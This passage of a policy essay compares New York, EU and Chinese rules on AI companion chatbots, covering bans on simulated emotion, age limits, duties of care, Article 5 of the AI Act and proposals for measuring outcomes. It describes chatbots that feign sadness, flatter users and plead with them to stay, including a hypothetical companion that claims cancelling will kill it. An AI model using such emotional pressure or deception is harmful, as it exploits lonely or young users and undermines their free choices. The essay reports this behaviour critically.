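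The KIDS Act would regulate a homework assistant as strictly as a companion. Roeingh observes that the Act's separate categories for companions and general chatbots have little legal significance because both carry the same duties. The default limit on memory would therefore stop a homework assistant from keeping a record that a pupil struggled with fractions last week. A clearer exception for schoolwork would do little harm, because few children would become emotionally attached to a chatbot just because it keeps such records.

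### Locks, blocks and duties

New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill* credits the attorney general's office and the child-safety advocacy group Common Sense Media with helping the sponsor develop New York's law. In *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), Common Sense Media objects to features that simulate companionship through personification and emotional engagement. Its founder, Jim Steyer, called the act "the strongest kids’ AI safety bill in the country", as Levy reports. In Europe, the children's rights network Eurochild welcomed the KIDS Act as a necessary step.

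Supporters' best argument is that the company chooses how its product talks to children, and no child needs software to claim that it is sad. The sponsor's memo described chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them. Removing that behaviour would not make a homework assistant less useful, and it would protect children whose parents haven't looked for a setting to turn it off.

ITIF, a think tank, prefers parental controls. Galissaire's survey weakens the case for relying on them with younger children, because parents who don't know that their child uses a chatbot won't adjust its settings. The survey found that 40% of French 11- and 12-year-olds used general-purpose AI at least weekly, while parents' answers put the figure at 26%.

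Civil-liberties objections are stronger where a law restricts words. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, says New York's vague wording raises First Amendment concerns. The group has a commercial interest, but the ruling against hidden like counts gives its argument some support. Clauses (b) to (e) apply because of what the chatbot says, and the ban on opinions is especially open to legal challenge. It would stop a chatbot from telling a 17-year-old that a poem is good or, perhaps, that a law is unjust. New York could drop "personal opinions" and keep "emotional appeals" without losing much protection. The act is severable, so a court could also remove one clause and leave the rest.

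Fraser and colleagues favour an open-ended duty of care and think that locking out children and blocking content are not enough. Duties within the relationship might require a companion to let users leave, encourage their other relationships and avoid exploiting what they confide. A provider would also have to give notice before changing or closing a companion.

Duties like these fit the problem better than a list of banned phrases. The law on doctors concentrates on abuse of the patient's trust, so no statute has to specify which sentences are too warm. But doctors have licensing boards, training and centuries of shared practice to interpret their duties, and companion providers have none of these. Legislators should therefore start with duties that are easy to test. China already has two, one on letting users leave a conversation and one on giving notice before a service closes.

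### Why most of the rules stop at 18

A state can more easily justify restricting what a company says to a child than what an adult chooses to read. Adults also have a strong claim to decide for themselves whether a simulated partner improves their lives. Rules for children are also politically easier, since the best-known lawsuits concern teenagers and few legislators will defend a company's right to offer children chatbots that flatter them.

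But the largest trials of emotional dependence enrolled adults, so the evidence is best for the group that most of these laws leave out. Dependence doesn't stop at eighteen, yet New York bars companions from expressing affection only until the user proves she is an adult.

A fixed age limit also puts very different children under the same rules. Roeingh notes that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. China's measures add a boundary at 14 and give elderly users extra guidance, but Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise them for using a single criterion to identify vulnerable people and propose adding mental state as another.

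That would protect a newly bereaved adult, whom an age limit would not cover. It would also require the provider to judge users' mental health from their conversations, and some people would reasonably prefer to be left alone. A duty to let every user leave without pleading with them to stay would protect the bereaved adult without requiring the provider to identify who is bereaved.

### What protects adults

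In the United States, the law protects adults mainly through notices and crisis protocols. All twelve state laws require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. Oregon's law has the strongest response requirement, under which providers must use clinical best practice when someone continues to express such thoughts after receiving a list of crisis resources. These rules help in an emergency but do nothing for someone who is slowly losing touch with friends. Adults can also sue for negligence or deception after harm has occurred.

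S9051B accidentally protects some adults, because those who decline the age check will get the version for minors, without flattery or declarations of love. Someone trying to cut down could choose that version deliberately, which is easier than resisting a companion that asks them to stay. The change may shock others, though. An adult in New York who has been in a relationship with a companion for two years could find on 1 January that it will no longer say it loves them unless they verify their age. Providers should warn users and offer the age check before then.

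The EU's main protection for adults is Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. A breach can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. To apply its ban on manipulation to a companion, an authority would have to establish four things:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing a person's ability to make an informed decision.
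3. The person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

A man might try to cancel a €20 monthly subscription after his divorce, then stay for another year because his AI companion says that cancelling will kill it. The claim would be deceptive, change his decision and cost him €240, but an authority would probably not call that significant harm. If he also stopped seeing his children, the harm would be significant, but the authority would have to show that the claim caused it. The company might add that training produced the claim and nobody wrote it on purpose.

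Article 5 also prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities that result from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This ban doesn't require a manipulative technique, but it does require distorted behaviour and significant harm. It could protect the housebound man with multiple sclerosis because of his disability. Loneliness isn't on the list, so a lawyer would have to argue that it counts as a social situation. Article 5 can therefore deal with the worst companions but is poorly suited to everyday pressure on users to stay.

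Enforcement has also been weak. *EU lawmakers raise pressure to crack down on AI-fueled online harm* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament asked in January why the Commission wasn't making more use of existing law, including the AI Act, against companion chatbots. The proposed Digital Fairness Act wouldn't require proof of significant harm, so it would help more adults than Article 5 of the AI Act does if courts accept that a chatbot's plea is part of an interface.

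China is the only one of the three to give adults broad protection from dependence, but its best rule doesn't depend on its political system. A democratic legislature could require every companion to end a conversation when an adult asks, and to process a cancellation without an emotional appeal. An American court might still treat the ban on emotional appeals as a restriction on speech. A state law would be more likely to survive if it instead required a cancel button outside the chat that worked immediately, because users could then cancel without delay and the law wouldn't restrict what the companion says.

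### What researchers could measure

No outcome data are available for these laws yet. China's measures are less than five months old, S9051B and nine of the twelve state laws have not taken effect, and the KIDS Act is still a proposal. Companies will soon be able to show that their chatbots claim to have feelings less often, but that would show compliance with the laws, not whether users have become less dependent on the chatbots.

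New York is a good place to measure the effect because its restrictions begin on a single day. Researchers could survey teenagers there and in a neighbouring state without similar rules before 1 January 2027, then ask the same people a year later about sleep, time with friends and difficulty cutting back. They should also ask which chatbots the teenagers use, since some may move to small apps that ignore the law.

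Crisis referrals would be a useful second measure. If New York's chatbots refer fewer teenagers to help after January, fewer teenagers may be in distress, they may be confiding in someone else, or the chatbots may no longer have access to what they said the day before. Companies could distinguish these explanations by checking stored conversations that they are no longer allowed to use in replies, to see how often chatbots missed a warning sign after an earlier disclosure.
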